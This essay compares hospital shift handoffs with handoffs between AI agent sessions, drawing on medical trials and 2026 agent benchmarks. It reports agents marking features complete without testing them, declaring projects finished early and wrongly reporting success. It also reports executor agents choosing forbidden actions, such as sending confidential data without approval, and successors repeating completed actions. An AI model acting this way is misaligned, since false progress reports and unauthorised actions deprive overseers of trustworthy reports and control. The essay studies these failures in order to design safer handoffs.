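The best-known version of the argument that agents don't build up know-how comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). Patel spent over a hundred hours working on small tools that use language models to help produce his show. He found that the models did many of the tasks passably at the first attempt but didn't get better at them the way a human employee would. He thinks this, rather than stodgy management, is why large companies have struggled to get human-like labor out of language models. In his view, employees are valuable less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practice. AI researchers call this ability continual learning.

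Patel illustrates the problem with a saxophone lesson. Suppose a student could make only one attempt, after which the teacher sent her away and wrote detailed instructions on what went wrong. The next student would read them, try to play, and fail, and the teacher would improve the instructions for the student after that. No student would ever learn to play this way, however good the instructions became. These lessons are a chain of handoffs, and they fail even when each handoff is careful and complete, because written instructions can't contain the skill.

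He also observes that a model often comes to understand what a user wants during a session, and that this understanding disappears when the session ends. If that is right, a handoff between agents destroys understanding that a handoff between people preserves. When a nurse goes home, her successor may lack her feel for the patient, but she still has it and still works for the hospital.

The saxophone example favors Patel's argument, because nobody can learn an instrument by reading about it. But much of what an agent learns in a software project fits into a sentence, such as that one test fails only when it runs directly after another. Patel himself thinks written summaries work better in software engineering, where most of the material is text, than they would elsewhere. His argument is therefore strongest for jobs that depend on taste, client relationships or a sense of what usually goes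 wrong.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, is less skeptical than Patel. He points out that once the technology is ready and he has worked out how to make an AI do something, he doesn't have to work it out again. Every new hire has to be taught from the start, but any number of later agent sessions can reuse a good set of instructions with no extra effort. Patel's hundred hours look less wasteful if thousands of sessions can use the result. This reply works for a task that recurs in much the same form, but it is weaker for a single long project, where each session has to learn things that nobody knew when the instructions were written.

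The broader claim has also weakened since June 2025. Agents have written a compiler and ported a large program without learning on the job in Patel's sense, with engineers making up for the gap through tests and instructions. Patel restated his position in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies spend heavily on training models in particular skills, such as using a web browser or Excel. He argues that if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, this training is pointless, and if they won't, artificial general intelligence is not close. His argument omits a third possibility, that models learn somewhat on the job and advance training is still worth its cost because it spares every customer the same early mistakes.

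He does expect gradual progress. He thought AI companies would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning and that was a real step towards it, but that human-level learning might take another five to ten years.

### What memory systems change

The first half of that forecast has held up fairly well. In May 2026 Anthropic announced a feature called "dreaming" for its hosted agents. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) describes agents reviewing recent events, looking for recurring mistakes and choosing what to store for future tasks. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* lists memory as a public beta and dreaming as a research preview, an earlier stage of release. Google made a similar service, Memory Bank, generally available in April 2026. According to Osmani, it selects memories from past sessions, ties them to a particular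 user and lets a later session search them.

With such a system, the engineer in Anthropic's comparison starts her shift with a notebook compiled from all the earlier shifts, including those on other tasks, rather than with no memory. Dreaming also removes one limitation of the ordinary handoff note, which an agent writes from a single session, often with little room left in its context window. A dreaming agent can compare several finished sessions and see which mistakes recurred.

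Mahes, a product manager at Anthropic, said in a talk on the new features that the retailer Rakuten had seen first-pass mistakes fall by 90 percent with memory, and that the legal AI company Harvey had seen its completion rate on a legal benchmark rise sixfold with dreaming. These are customers' results reported by the seller. They come from repeated, similar tasks, where lessons carry over most easily, so they don't show how well memory supports one long project in which every session faces something new. In the same talk, Anthropic described continuous self-learning as "kind of unsolved".

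Anthropic acknowledges a difficulty that memory systems share with any handoff note: Claude has to choose what to save before it is clear what will come next. Memory systems also store text and leave the model unchanged, so they pass on only what an agent can put into words. In Patel's saxophone example, this would give each student better instructions, but the student would still be playing for the first time.

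Stored memories can also be wrong. Osmani describes "memory drift", in which an agent learns a shortcut from a few unusual cases and then applies it everywhere. Experienced people form bad habits the same way, but when a nurse has a bad habit of her own, the colleague who takes over may well notice it. If every agent session reads the same memory, the next session will have the same habit and be less likely to notice it.

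## The case that human handoff methods still work for AI agents

On a third view, deciding what goes into a handoff note and what the successor does with it is much the same problem for an AI agent as for a nurse, so human methods should carry over whether agents lose more or less at a handoff than people do. For example, a file can do the same job for an agent as the printed sheet does for a nurse, however good or bad the agent's memory is.

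Developers can act on this view without settling how *L*, *F* and *C* compare, because a method that reduces *L*, the errors from lost or garbled information, is useful in any case. But some human methods rely on things agents may not have. For instance, encouraging successors to ask more questions achieves little if the predecessor's session has already ended.

### A handoff format in nine hospitals

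I-PASS, the format that AHRQ thinks probably improves patient outcomes, is named after its five parts: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver. The departing doctor rates how sick the patient is, summarizes the case, lists the tasks for the next shift, and explains what might go wrong and what to do about it. The incoming doctor then repeats the main points, a step doctors call read-back, so that the departing doctor can correct any misunderstanding.

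Starmer and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, introduced the I-PASS handoff program on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. At each hospital they counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing the program, and then counted again for six months at the same time of year. Residents had to hand over every patient in writing and in person. Research nurses searched medical records, incident reports and staff surveys for possible errors, covering 10,740 admissions. Two physicians then classified each incident without knowing which period it came from.

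Medical errors fell 23 percent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm to patients fell 30 percent, from 4.7 to 3.3 cases. The spoken handoff took about two and a half minutes per patient in both periods, so the improvement did not come from longer conversations. Unpreventable harm, such as an unforeseeable reaction to the right drug, stayed at about 3 cases per 100 admissions. If the patients had been less sick in the second period, this figure should have fallen too.

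If I-PASS reduced errors, it did so by reducing the information lost at the handoff or by improving the successor's second look at the case, since it does not make anyone less tired. Agents can in principle benefit from both.

The trial had no comparison group of hospitals that kept their old handoff methods, so other changes between the two periods may have contributed to the fall in errors. A single outside event is an unlikely explanation because the hospitals started in three waves. Handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. One hospital's rate fell from 54.0 to 29.8 errors per 100 admissions, while the rate across the other eight fell by about 17 percent.

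The breakdown by type of error is also a little odd. Medication errors, by far the most common kind, hardly changed, although a better handoff should prevent mistakes like a missing allergy or dose. Errors in taking patients' histories and examining them fell from 43 to zero. Training seldom eliminates a whole class of mistakes, so perhaps people also recorded or classified these errors differently. The nurses who searched for errors knew which period they were in.

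The biggest difficulty in copying I-PASS is that hospitals introduced it as part of a package. They also held a two-hour workshop and an hour of role play, provided a computer course, trained senior doctors, watched residents hand over and gave them feedback, and put up posters. Starmer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which parts mattered most. Only the format fits easily into an agent's instructions. But much of the rest was meant to get busy doctors to use the format at all, and an agent that has the instruction in its context window doesn't need posters to remind it.

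### What Anthropic took from engineers

Anthropic took ideas from human engineers for its November 2025 harness, but the result has a lot in common with I-PASS. In the first session, an initializer agent with its own instructions turns a short request into the files that later sessions will need. It lists more than 200 features that the finished application should have, writes a script that starts the application, creates a progress file and sets up a Git repository. In each later session, a coding agent works on one feature at a time.

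A coding agent begins by reading the progress file and the Git history. It then starts the application and quickly tests the basic functions before writing anything new. After finishing a feature, the agent tests it in a browser as a user would, saves the code with a description of the change, and updates the progress file. In the feature list, it may change only the mark that shows whether a feature passes its test. According to notes on a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), a conference organizer, Anthropic chose JSON, a strict data format, for this list because its models were less likely to overwrite it.

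Each rule addresses a failure that Anthropic had seen. An agent that finds a working application can't easily declare the project finished while dozens of features are still marked as failing. Working on one feature at a time makes a session less likely to run out of context halfway through. The browser test is there because agents often marked features as complete without checking that they worked from start to finish. JR Academy, in a guide to building such harnesses, adds that without the test at the start of each session, new code can hide an existing fault.

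The parts of I-PASS have counterparts in the harness to varying degrees.

| I-PASS | Anthropic's 2025 harness | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | Test at the start of each session | Partial: the successor learns at once if something is badly wrong, but finds it out alone |
| Patient summary | Progress file and Git history | Close |
| Action list | Feature list | Close, and stricter, because agents may not remove items |
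| Situation awareness and contingency plans | No separate place, though an agent can put warnings in the progress file | Weak |
| Synthesis by receiver (read-back) | None | None |

In the hospitals, severity ratings, read-back and written contingency plans became significantly more common at all nine sites. Summaries and to-do lists improved at only five to seven sites, perhaps because many doctors were already writing them. Anthropic's harness is therefore strongest in the parts of a handoff that I-PASS changed least. The trial can't show that severity ratings, read-back and contingency plans caused the fall in errors, but a developer who leaves them out is omitting the parts that I-PASS changed most.

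The harness has no step for the successor to ask questions or read back the handoff, but a developer could change that design. They could start the new session before closing the old one, have the successor summarize the situation, and let the predecessor correct the summary. The predecessor would need to keep some of its context window free for this, and the exchange would use extra tokens at every handoff.

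The harness has one advantage over I-PASS, because the successor checks the work itself by starting the application and testing it. Read-back shows only whether the successor has understood the predecessor, so a successor can repeat a predecessor's mistake perfectly. The hospital equivalent of testing the application would be to examine the patient before accepting the handoff.

Practitioners have praised the design. InfoQ (2026) quotes one of them, Artem Bredikhin, who says that long-running agents fail because "every new context window is amnesia" and that structure was the breakthrough. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* credits the harness with enabling Claude to build production-quality web applications. Such successes show that the parts work together, but not how much the progress file or the feature list adds, or how the same model would have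 done with an ordinary note. Anthropic has since moved to a design with a planner, a generator that writes the code and a separate evaluator, so the harness now includes a second look at the work.

Other developers have borrowed from human record-keeping with even less evidence. *ESAA-Conversational* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) describes software that copies the visible conversations of several coding agents into a permanent log and uses it to build a handoff file, a list of decisions and a list of tasks. The agents record the decisions and their reasons, but the software does the copying, so old entries can't lose information through rewriting, as the nurses' notes did. The evidence for this design is a single case study in which Codex, Claude and Grok used the system while helping to build it. The log held 570 events, and the study did not compare these agents with agents that worked without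 the system.

### The same history in a better format

A controlled test of structured notes must keep the predecessor, the moment of handoff and the length of the notes constant. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) introduces HSC-Bench, a set of 1,039 tasks built to meet these conditions. GPT-5 did the first part of each task, and then six other models separately took over from the same point.

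Li and colleagues tested successors with two texts of equal token length. One was the end of the transcript, word for word. The other was what they call structured state, in which GPT-4.1 had organized the facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work. On the continuation tasks, they also tested the successors with the full history.

In 300 of the benchmark's tasks, the successor had to find the code relevant to an unresolved problem in a real software project. In the other 739, it had to continue invented work, such as dealing with a customer's order after the predecessor had changed the delivery address. Software then checked 8 to 17 requirements per task. Most concerned what the successor reported about the state of the work, so the continuation tasks resemble a read-back more than an ordinary shift.

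For GPT-5.4, Li and colleagues also tested a prose summary and a statement of the correct current state, though no real predecessor could guarantee that such a statement was correct.

| What GPT-5.4 received | Average share of requirements met | Tasks with every requirement met |
|---|---|---|
| Prose summary | 87.3% | 42.8% |
| End of the transcript | 89.7% | 44.7% |
| Structured state | 92.8% | 52.1% |
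| Full history | 94.5% | 57.9% |
| Correct current state | 98.3% | 85.3% |

Structured state closed a little over half of the score gap between the end of the transcript and the full history, while the prose summary did slightly worse than the raw transcript. The length limit cut off the ends of some summaries, but structured state still scored 3 points higher on average on tasks where the summary was intact and both texts drew on the same information. This is fairly good evidence that headings help, at least for GPT-5.4.

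Even with the full history, GPT-5.4 missed at least one requirement in 42 percent of tasks. Few of these failures can count as handoff loss, because GPT-5, working from its own full history with no handoff, met every requirement in only 53.0 percent of tasks. That is hardly more than GPT-5.4 managed with structured state. The comparison favors the successor, GPT-5.4, because it is a newer model. Even so, much of the difficulty seems to lie in working out the current state from a long record, which is hard for the predecessor too.

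The code-finding tasks show most clearly why organized notes help. All six models found the relevant lines more accurately with structured state, and GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.08 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. The predecessor had often looked at an important file early and then moved to another one. Structured state kept 93 percent of the relevant file paths that had come up before the handoff, while the end of the transcript kept 13 percent. Structured state also improved the reporting of failed attempts, which the note in the database example left out. Across the six models, the share of progress reports that correctly included a rejected attempt rose from 68 to 78 percent.

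Kimi K2's results suggest that one format does not suit every successor. With structured state, it met every requirement in 36.5 percent of tasks, up from 27.5 percent, but its average score fell from 82.8 to 79.5. It did better on tasks about earlier conversations and much worse on tasks that required tools. A developer who counts flawless tasks would adopt the format for Kimi K2, but one who worries about tasks going badly wrong might not. Of the 739 continuation tasks, 536 improved for at least one model, but only 48 improved for all six.

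The gains in flawless tasks are also fragile. When Li and colleagues also required the successor to give the order's status in a particular field of its report, GPT-5.4 kept most of its gain, but the five other models had fewer flawless tasks with structured state than with the transcript. For four of those five, the difference could be due to chance. The choice of tasks also favors structured state, because Li and colleagues kept only those that depended on earlier history. In a job where the last few steps contain everything the successor needs, the end of the transcript would do much better.

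### Requirements that turn into remarks

A handoff note can contain every relevant fact and still mislead the successor about what to do. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that wants to send a vendor a summary that includes confidential details. One agent notices that nobody may send the summary without security approval, which is missing. The handoff note mentions the missing approval but calls it a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that approval is missing and tries to send the summary anyway.

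Sun and colleagues call such a requirement a blocker, because it rules out an action until someone has resolved it. They ran 1,296 trials with six model configurations. In every trial, a reviewer with access to all the information had correctly identified the blocker. A model then wrote a handoff note under pressure, such as an existing plan or a request to shorten the text. Finally, an executor chose an action from the note without seeing the company's full rules. The researchers counted a blocker as disabled if the note weakened it to a caveat, postponed it or left out information needed to act on it.

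| How the note treated the blocker | Blockers disabled | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Passed it on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Left the approval for the next agent to deal with | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Summarized it repeatedly | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Summarized it in a format that kept the key fields | 27.8% | 0% |

Repeated summarizing disabled more blockers than passing on responsibility did, but led to about half as many forbidden actions. An executor with a vague note may still happen to choose a safe action, but it seems more inclined to go ahead with a note that leaves the decision to the executor.

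In a separate set of trials, executors with damaged notes chose the forbidden action 81.2 percent of the time. Adding only a stop instruction as a label reduced this to zero. Adding only the missing condition, for example that the security team had not approved the document, left it at 73.4 percent. Restoring the facts made little difference unless the note also stated what followed from them.

The stop label serves much the same purpose as the severity rating in I-PASS, which shows the successor how urgent a case is before the details begin. But it worked so well partly because Sun and colleagues told the executor to treat the note as authoritative, to choose a safe alternative if the note contained an explicit blocker, and not to let mere caveats stop it. Hospital labels also depend on rules the reader already has, since an allergy warning is useful only if the next doctor knows not to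 prescribe the drug. An agent without such instructions might respond less reliably to the label or be more wary of the caveat.

The percentages do not measure how often blockers disappear in practice, because the tasks were synthetic, with a short list of possible actions, and most conditions deliberately put the blocker under pressure. The chains of repeated summaries were simulated within a single response. Results also varied widely by model. Across all conditions combined, GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning disabled 3 percent of blockers in a smaller follow-up, while a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro disabled 70 percent in the main trials.

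Responsibility can also become unclear at hospital handoffs. In the emergency departments that Cheung and colleagues described, two physicians seemed to be in charge. In Sun and colleagues' trials, the danger was that nobody would take responsibility, because the predecessor left the approval to whoever came next and the successor treated it as optional. The usual human remedy, naming the person responsible, helped in these trials too. Adding only the name of the authority that could resolve the blocker cut forbidden actions from 81.2 to 21.9 percent, though a plain instruction to stop cut them by more. In the emergency departments, naming the responsible doctor would probably help more than an instruction to stop, because the nurses knew that they needed a decision but went to the wrong doctor for it.

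A developer can also leave the note as it is and make the successor more careful. Sun and colleagues replayed 64 damaged notes, this time telling the successor to check whether the action was authorized. The share of forbidden actions fell from 85.2 to 1.6 percent. This corresponds to the nurse who questions what she reads, and it may be easier to apply. Its weakness is that the note stays damaged, so in a longer chain every later session has to be just as careful.

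### An invoice paid twice

A successor can also do damage by repeating work, as the nurse in the AHRQ handbook nearly did with an unrecorded dose of morphine. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the same danger for agents, using the example of a user who asks an agent to pay an invoice and send on the receipt. The first model selects invoice INV-42, the user confirms the choice, and the payment goes through. Then a second model takes over. It will pay the invoice twice if it starts from the beginning, and it will leave the receipt unsent if it sees the payment and just reports success.

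The invoice example is invented, but some successors in HSC-Bench did repeat completed work. Li and colleagues examined 19 tasks in which both kinds of note recorded that the predecessor had already changed a delivery address. Successors with structured state changed it again in two of 114 runs, both on the same task. None did so with the end of the transcript. Across all the tool tasks, successors reported completed actions correctly 87 percent of the time with structured state and 77 percent with the transcript. Yet with structured state they repeated an address change in 18 of 2,316 runs, compared with 12 with the transcript. These numbers are small, and setting the same address twice is harmless, but even one repeat in a hundred would be far too many for a payment.

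This is a problem for read-back, too. An agent that can correctly repeat that a job is done may still do it again, so a good answer is weaker reassurance from an agent than one would expect from a nurse. Deng and colleagues check what the successor intends to do instead:

1. Before the successor proposes anything, the system draws up a fixed list of what is settled and what remains. For the invoice, the choice of INV-42 and the payment are settled, and sending the receipt remains.
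2. The successor writes a plan for all of the remaining work. Where possible, it tries the plan out on a copy of the environment, so that nothing real changes.
3. Software compares the whole plan with the list. It rejects a plan that pays again or omits the receipt. Once a plan passes, the system carries it out, and the task counts as complete only when the real tools have confirmed every item.

The system fills the role of the departing doctor, who listens to the read-back and corrects it. The system's check is stricter than the doctor's because the successor cannot act until its plan has passed.

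Deng and colleagues tested the method on five sets of tool-use tasks. GPT-5.4 mini, a cheaper model, started each task, and GPT-5.5 took over if needed. When GPT-5.5 continued from where GPT-5.4 mini had stopped, the average success rate was 58.9 percent. The fixed list raised it to 62.1 percent, and having GPT-5.5 write a full plan raised it to 65.4 percent. With the final checks, the rate reached 70.8 percent. The total cost fell from $68.82 to $38.80, partly because the system stopped poor plans early.

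GPT-5.5 scored 69.6 percent when it did every task alone from the start, which cost about $108. A direct takeover scored almost 11 points lower. Some of that gap could have come from bad early work by the cheaper model, but the full method closed the gap from the same handoff points, so most of the loss must have come from how the successor took over. This gives some support to the view that good procedures can fix handoffs, though letting the successor revise a rejected plan also gives it extra attempts.

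The checks mostly caught omissions. Of 43 rejected plans in the records that Deng and colleagues audited, 25 had left out some of the remaining work. Anthropic saw the same mistake on a larger scale when agents declared a project finished too early. Both problems have a similar remedy, which is to give the successor a list it can't shorten.

Such a list protects only the items on it. In the audit, it included 62 of the 68 lasting changes that the tasks required. The six it missed were updates that the request implied but did not name, and in two cases the system then wrongly reported success. A nurse who forgets to mention a task makes the same kind of error, and read-back will not reveal it. The method also did not fully make up for a weak predecessor. When Claude Haiku 4.5 started the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol finished them, the success rate was 5 points lower than when GPT-5.6 Sol worked alone.

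### Tested remedies and borrowed ones

The experiments support some parts of I-PASS for agents but did not test I-PASS itself. The evidence is strongest for checking the successor's understanding before it acts, because Deng and colleagues measured task success and added their checks one at a time. Results from six models on the code-finding tasks support organizing the note under headings, but the effect on continued work depends on the model and the scoring. Clear warnings and named responsibility worked in Sun and colleagues' trials, where the executor was told how to treat them.

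Anthropic's progress file, feature list and opening test are still borrowed practices that have worked well in use. There is even less evidence for contingency plans. A note on what to do if the failing test came back might save a later session hours, but none of these experiments tested that kind of advice on its own. They also didn't let the successor ask its predecessor questions, or give the predecessor feedback on its notes, as the hospitals did with their residents.

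The studies also differ in how many handoffs they cover. The hospitals used I-PASS shift after shift for months, so their results include any effects that built up over many handoffs. Li and colleagues and Deng and colleagues each studied one handoff at a time. An error that a careful successor would correct after one handoff could become accepted as fact after ten, and a strict format might preserve it as reliably as it preserves correct information.

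Developers have an advantage over hospitals in settling these questions because they can restore a saved session and rerun the handoff with one part of the note removed, as Sun and colleagues did with their damaged notes. Starmer and colleagues could not give the same patient to the same doctor twice, with and without a contingency plan. Rerunning a handoff in Anthropic's harness without the feature list, then without the progress file, would show which of them the next session needs.

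## Whether long sessions tire an AI agent in another way

Hospitals accept what is lost at a shift change partly because the alternative is an exhausted doctor. A model's work can also deteriorate over a long session, for reasons unrelated to sleep. A new session then brings some of the benefit of a rested colleague, and a developer has to weigh that benefit against what is lost in the handoff. If agents never got worse during a session, *F*, the number of errors that rest prevents, would be zero for them, and developers should use as few handoffs as possible.

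### Tired doctors or more handoffs

Lack of sleep clearly harms doctors' work. *Burnout and fatigue amongst internal medicine residents* likens the mental impairment after 24 hours awake to that of a blood alcohol level above the legal driving limit. In an early study, interns (first-year doctors) made almost twice as many errors reading electrocardiograms after a shift of 24 hours or more as after a night's sleep. Shorter shifts allow more sleep, but they also require doctors to hand over more patients.

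*Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors* (Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues, 2004) compared two intern schedules in two intensive care units at a Boston hospital. On the traditional schedule, interns worked up to 34 hours at a stretch. The new schedule split each long shift between a day intern and a night intern, so nobody was scheduled for more than about 16 hours. Physicians followed the interns day and night to record suspected errors, and two other physicians rated each incident without knowing which schedule it came from. Interns made 36 percent more serious errors on the traditional schedule, and 5.6 times as many serious errors in diagnosis.

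The researchers tried to limit the harm from the extra handoffs. They gave interns a template for handing over patients, scheduled an hour when both interns were present, and had a senior resident supervise. They also added a fourth intern to each team of three so that shorter hours would not leave each intern with more patients.

Some of the same researchers later ran a larger trial, ROSTERS (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020, *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts*). Six children's intensive care units worked on each of two schedules for a year, in random order, and the researchers collected data during the last eight months of each year. They expected shorter shifts to reduce errors again, but errors rose.

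| | Boston trial (2004) | ROSTERS (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors by the doctors studied, long shifts | 136.0 per 1,000 patient-days | 79.0 per 1,000 patient-days |
| Serious errors by the doctors studied, short shifts | 100.1 per 1,000 patient-days | 97.1 per 1,000 patient-days |
| Staffing on the short shifts | One intern added to each team of three | Patients per resident rose from 6.7 to 8.8 |

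Fatigue probably doesn't explain the rise in errors, because residents on the shorter shifts slept almost four hours more per week and did better on tests of mental performance. Handoffs are a more likely explanation, since more patients were handed off each evening at all six hospitals. But errors rose at only three of the hospitals, stayed about the same at two, and fell by roughly three quarters at one.

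Landrigan and colleagues suspect that workload was the cause, because errors rose at the three hospitals where residents already had the most patients and fell at the one where they had the fewest. Workloads differed widely even before the trial. According to Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers*, residents at one site had four or five patients each, while those at another had ten. The statistics cannot confirm this explanation, however. After adjustment for patients per resident, the short shifts had 46 percent fewer errors, 26 percent fewer or 32 percent more, depending on how the analysis handled the patient numbers.

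A third trial, iCOMPARE, measured deaths rather than errors. In *Patient Safety Outcomes under Flexible and Standard Resident Duty-Hour Rules*, Silber, Bellini and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 63 training programs to the standard limits on hours or to flexible rules without a limit on shift length. Under the flexible rules, 12.5 percent of patients died within 30 days, compared with 12.6 percent the year before (HealthDay News, 2019). By the trial's criterion, this change was no worse than the change under the standard rules. But residents slept about as long under the flexible rules as under the standard ones, so the trial hardly compared tired doctors with rested ones. Most errors also don't kill anyone, and Landrigan and colleagues doubt that the trial had enough statistical power.

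For ROSTERS, the equation for a handoff's net effect has an additional term for workload, which may have been larger than all the others. The Boston trial kept workload constant and supported its handoffs well, and rest prevented more errors than the extra handoffs caused. This is good evidence, though from a single hospital, that a handoff can do more good than harm.

Developers of agents can largely ignore the workload term, because adding a session requires more tokens rather than another doctor's salary, and dividing a task among more sessions doesn't give any of them more to do. The balance therefore depends mainly on how much performance deteriorates over a long session and how much information the handoff loses.

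### Length, without any distraction

A model can have the right fact in its context window and still fail to use it. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) lengthened short problems by inserting thousands of tokens of unrelated essays between the facts at the beginning and the question at the end. They separately checked whether the model could recite the problem. With 30,000 tokens in total, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy in answering them was still 24.2 percent lower than with the short versions.

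The essays might have distracted the model, so the researchers replaced them with blank space. They then blocked the model from attending to the filler at all, so that it processed the same words as in the short version, only farther apart. Llama's score on programming problems still fell from 57.3 percent to 7.3 percent with 30,000 blocked tokens. Du and colleagues connect this drop to a bias that models acquire in training about where in a text the relevant words will be.

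Larger commercial models were less affected. With 30,000 tokens of blank space added, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics but still added simple numbers perfectly, and Gemini 2.0 did slightly better on the mathematics than it had without the blank space. The risk from length therefore varies with the model and the task, and is less regular than human sleepiness.

The researchers tested a remedy that works like a small context reset. The model first recites the relevant facts, then receives a new, short prompt containing only those facts and the question. On school mathematics with about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised the score of Mistral 7B, another small model, from 35.5 to 66.7 percent. GPT-4o, tested on questions about documents, gained about 4 points at most.

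These models could see the question while choosing which facts to recite, but an agent writing a handoff note can't. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) includes this difficulty in its mathematical model, where the agent must commit to a summary before the question arrives. The experiment with recited facts therefore shows how much a reset can help when the handoff loses almost no information.

### Early guesses and old mistakes

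The content of the context window also matters, not just its length. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same requests either in one message or in pieces over several turns. In one example, a simulated user asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then adds over the following turns that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, he wants 60, and two melt every 15 minutes. Across six kinds of task, average performance fell from 90 percent when models received the whole request at once to 65 percent when they received it in pieces.

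The drop appeared even in two-turn conversations, so a full context window can't be the main cause. The models tended to propose a complete answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on that answer even after the user supplied the missing facts. Their best attempts were only slightly worse than before, but the gap between their best and worst attempts grew much wider.

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute the diagnosis, arguing that the models misunderstand what the user wants rather than lose any ability. Both explanations support stating the final requirements in one place in the handoff note. If a company corrects an agent's instructions ten times during a session, such a note gives the successor a complete request without its predecessor's early guesses.

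An agent's own errors can do similar harm. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave each model a list of words with a number attached to each. On every turn, the model had to add the number for a given word to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured its accuracy on the hundredth turn.

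When the history contains no errors, any decline must come from the length of the conversation, and the largest models showed almost none. As the share of wrong answers in the history rose, even these models became less accurate. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this follows from how models learn. Much of their training rewards predicting the likeliest continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another. People usually improve at a repetitive task with practice, so evidence from people would lead us to expect the opposite of this decline. Telling the models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem, while removing the history reduced it.

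Models that reason before answering did much better. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were equally accurate on the hundredth turn no matter how many of their earlier answers were wrong. Most leading models now reason first, so this form of decline may be smaller than it was in 2025. But the Qwen3 models did not refer back to their previous answers in their reasoning, and a coding agent often has to. In the database example, it has to build on the code it has already changed to convert the remaining queries.

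### Shorter contexts for the models of 2026

Tests on newer models suggest that a shorter context can still help, although not every model benefits. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) compares agents that answer questions about data using either the full transcript or a compacted version. On the DataClaw benchmark, compaction raised GPT-5.4's score by 6.4 points, and by 14.7 points in the study's baseline agent. GPT-5.4 gained on tasks of every length, so running out of context space can't explain the improvement.

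This doesn't prove that GPT-5.4 gets worse as its window fills, because compaction also reorganizes information. HSC-Bench showed that GPT-5.4 works better from organized notes than from a raw transcript of the same length. For the model GLM, running out of space was the more likely problem. On a different benchmark, it gained 7.1 points where its full transcript had overflowed the window and 0.9 points elsewhere, though that difference could be due to chance.

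Weaker agents sometimes did worse with compaction. Among those that tended to stop early, the share of runs that turned into long repetition rose from 11 to 23 percent. The agents also made 1.7 to 3.1 times as many model calls, and the rewritten prompts could no longer use the provider's cache, which makes repeated text cheaper to process.

That extra loss depends on the method. *CliffCompaction* (2026) describes coding agents that shorten their context by fixed rules and match or exceed the performance of agents with the full context, at lower cost. *Terminal-World* (2026) describes a case where compaction went wrong. Command output overflowed an agent's window, and the harness summarized the history. The agent then confidently proposed solutions as new that were logically the same as ones that had already failed, and kept doing so until it ran out of time. The same kind of information is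 lost in the database example, where the note omits two failed repairs. Both cases show that shortening the context doesn't help if it removes information the agent needs.

According to *Slipstream* (2026), agent systems usually compact the context well before the window fills, to avoid the decline. Most coding sessions, however, are too short to need compaction. *TraceLab* (2026) used sudden drops in input length to detect compactions and found at least one in 9.7 percent of sessions (18.4 percent for Codex and 4.5 percent for Claude). Sessions with any compaction averaged 3.7 compactions, so the gains and losses fall mostly on a small number of long jobs.

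### Hurrying to finish

Anthropic uses the term "context anxiety" for Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to wrap up its work early. The term describes behavior and does not imply that the model feels anything. The model's estimate of its context limit, which may differ from the real limit, triggers the behavior. In this respect, the model is more like a worker rushing to finish before a shift ends than like a tired one.

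Anthropic found that compaction was not enough for Sonnet 4.5, although it should help if lack of space is the problem. Anthropic says this is because compaction doesn't give the agent a clean slate. A context reset with a structured handoff removed the behavior, but it made the harness more complicated, used more tokens, added waiting time, and created a risk that the handoff would leave out something the next agent needed.

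The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because both methods replace a long text with a short one. Compaction, however, summarizes only the earlier part of a session, so any recent remarks by the agent about finishing quickly stay in its context and may encourage more of the same, much as old mistakes did in the running-total experiment. The structured handoff may also have helped by stating the next steps. Anthropic does not separate these possibilities in its account.

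*Lost in Context* (2026) reports that when models' reasoning on the Towers of Hanoi contained anxious remarks about context, their accuracy was lower and they cut their answers short. The same pattern appeared when models had to find the shortest path through a network, and its strength varied from model to model. A hard problem could produce both the remarks and the failures, so the remarks may not be the cause.

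Later models needed less of this support. Anthropic dropped the resets with Claude Opus 4.5, and with Opus 4.6 it also stopped dividing the work into separate stages for each feature. In one test after these changes, the agent coding a music production program worked coherently for more than two hours. A developer may find that next year's model no longer needs the breaks that this year's did, whereas hospital doctors will still need sleep.

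### When a fresh session is worth the handoff

An agent's decline depends on what is in its context window, and time has no direct effect. If a developer pauses a session for a week, it resumes in the same condition. A session that reads three enormous test logs can deteriorate within minutes, while one that makes small changes may run all day without trouble.

A reset therefore works faster and more reliably than rest, because the old text is gone as soon as the new session starts. Shorter shifts do not guarantee that doctors are less tired. *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency* reviewed six randomized trials that examined outcomes such as sleep and alertness, and three of them found no clear difference in fatigue. However, a reset removes only what the handoff note leaves out, so if the note repeats a wrong assumption, the new session starts with it.

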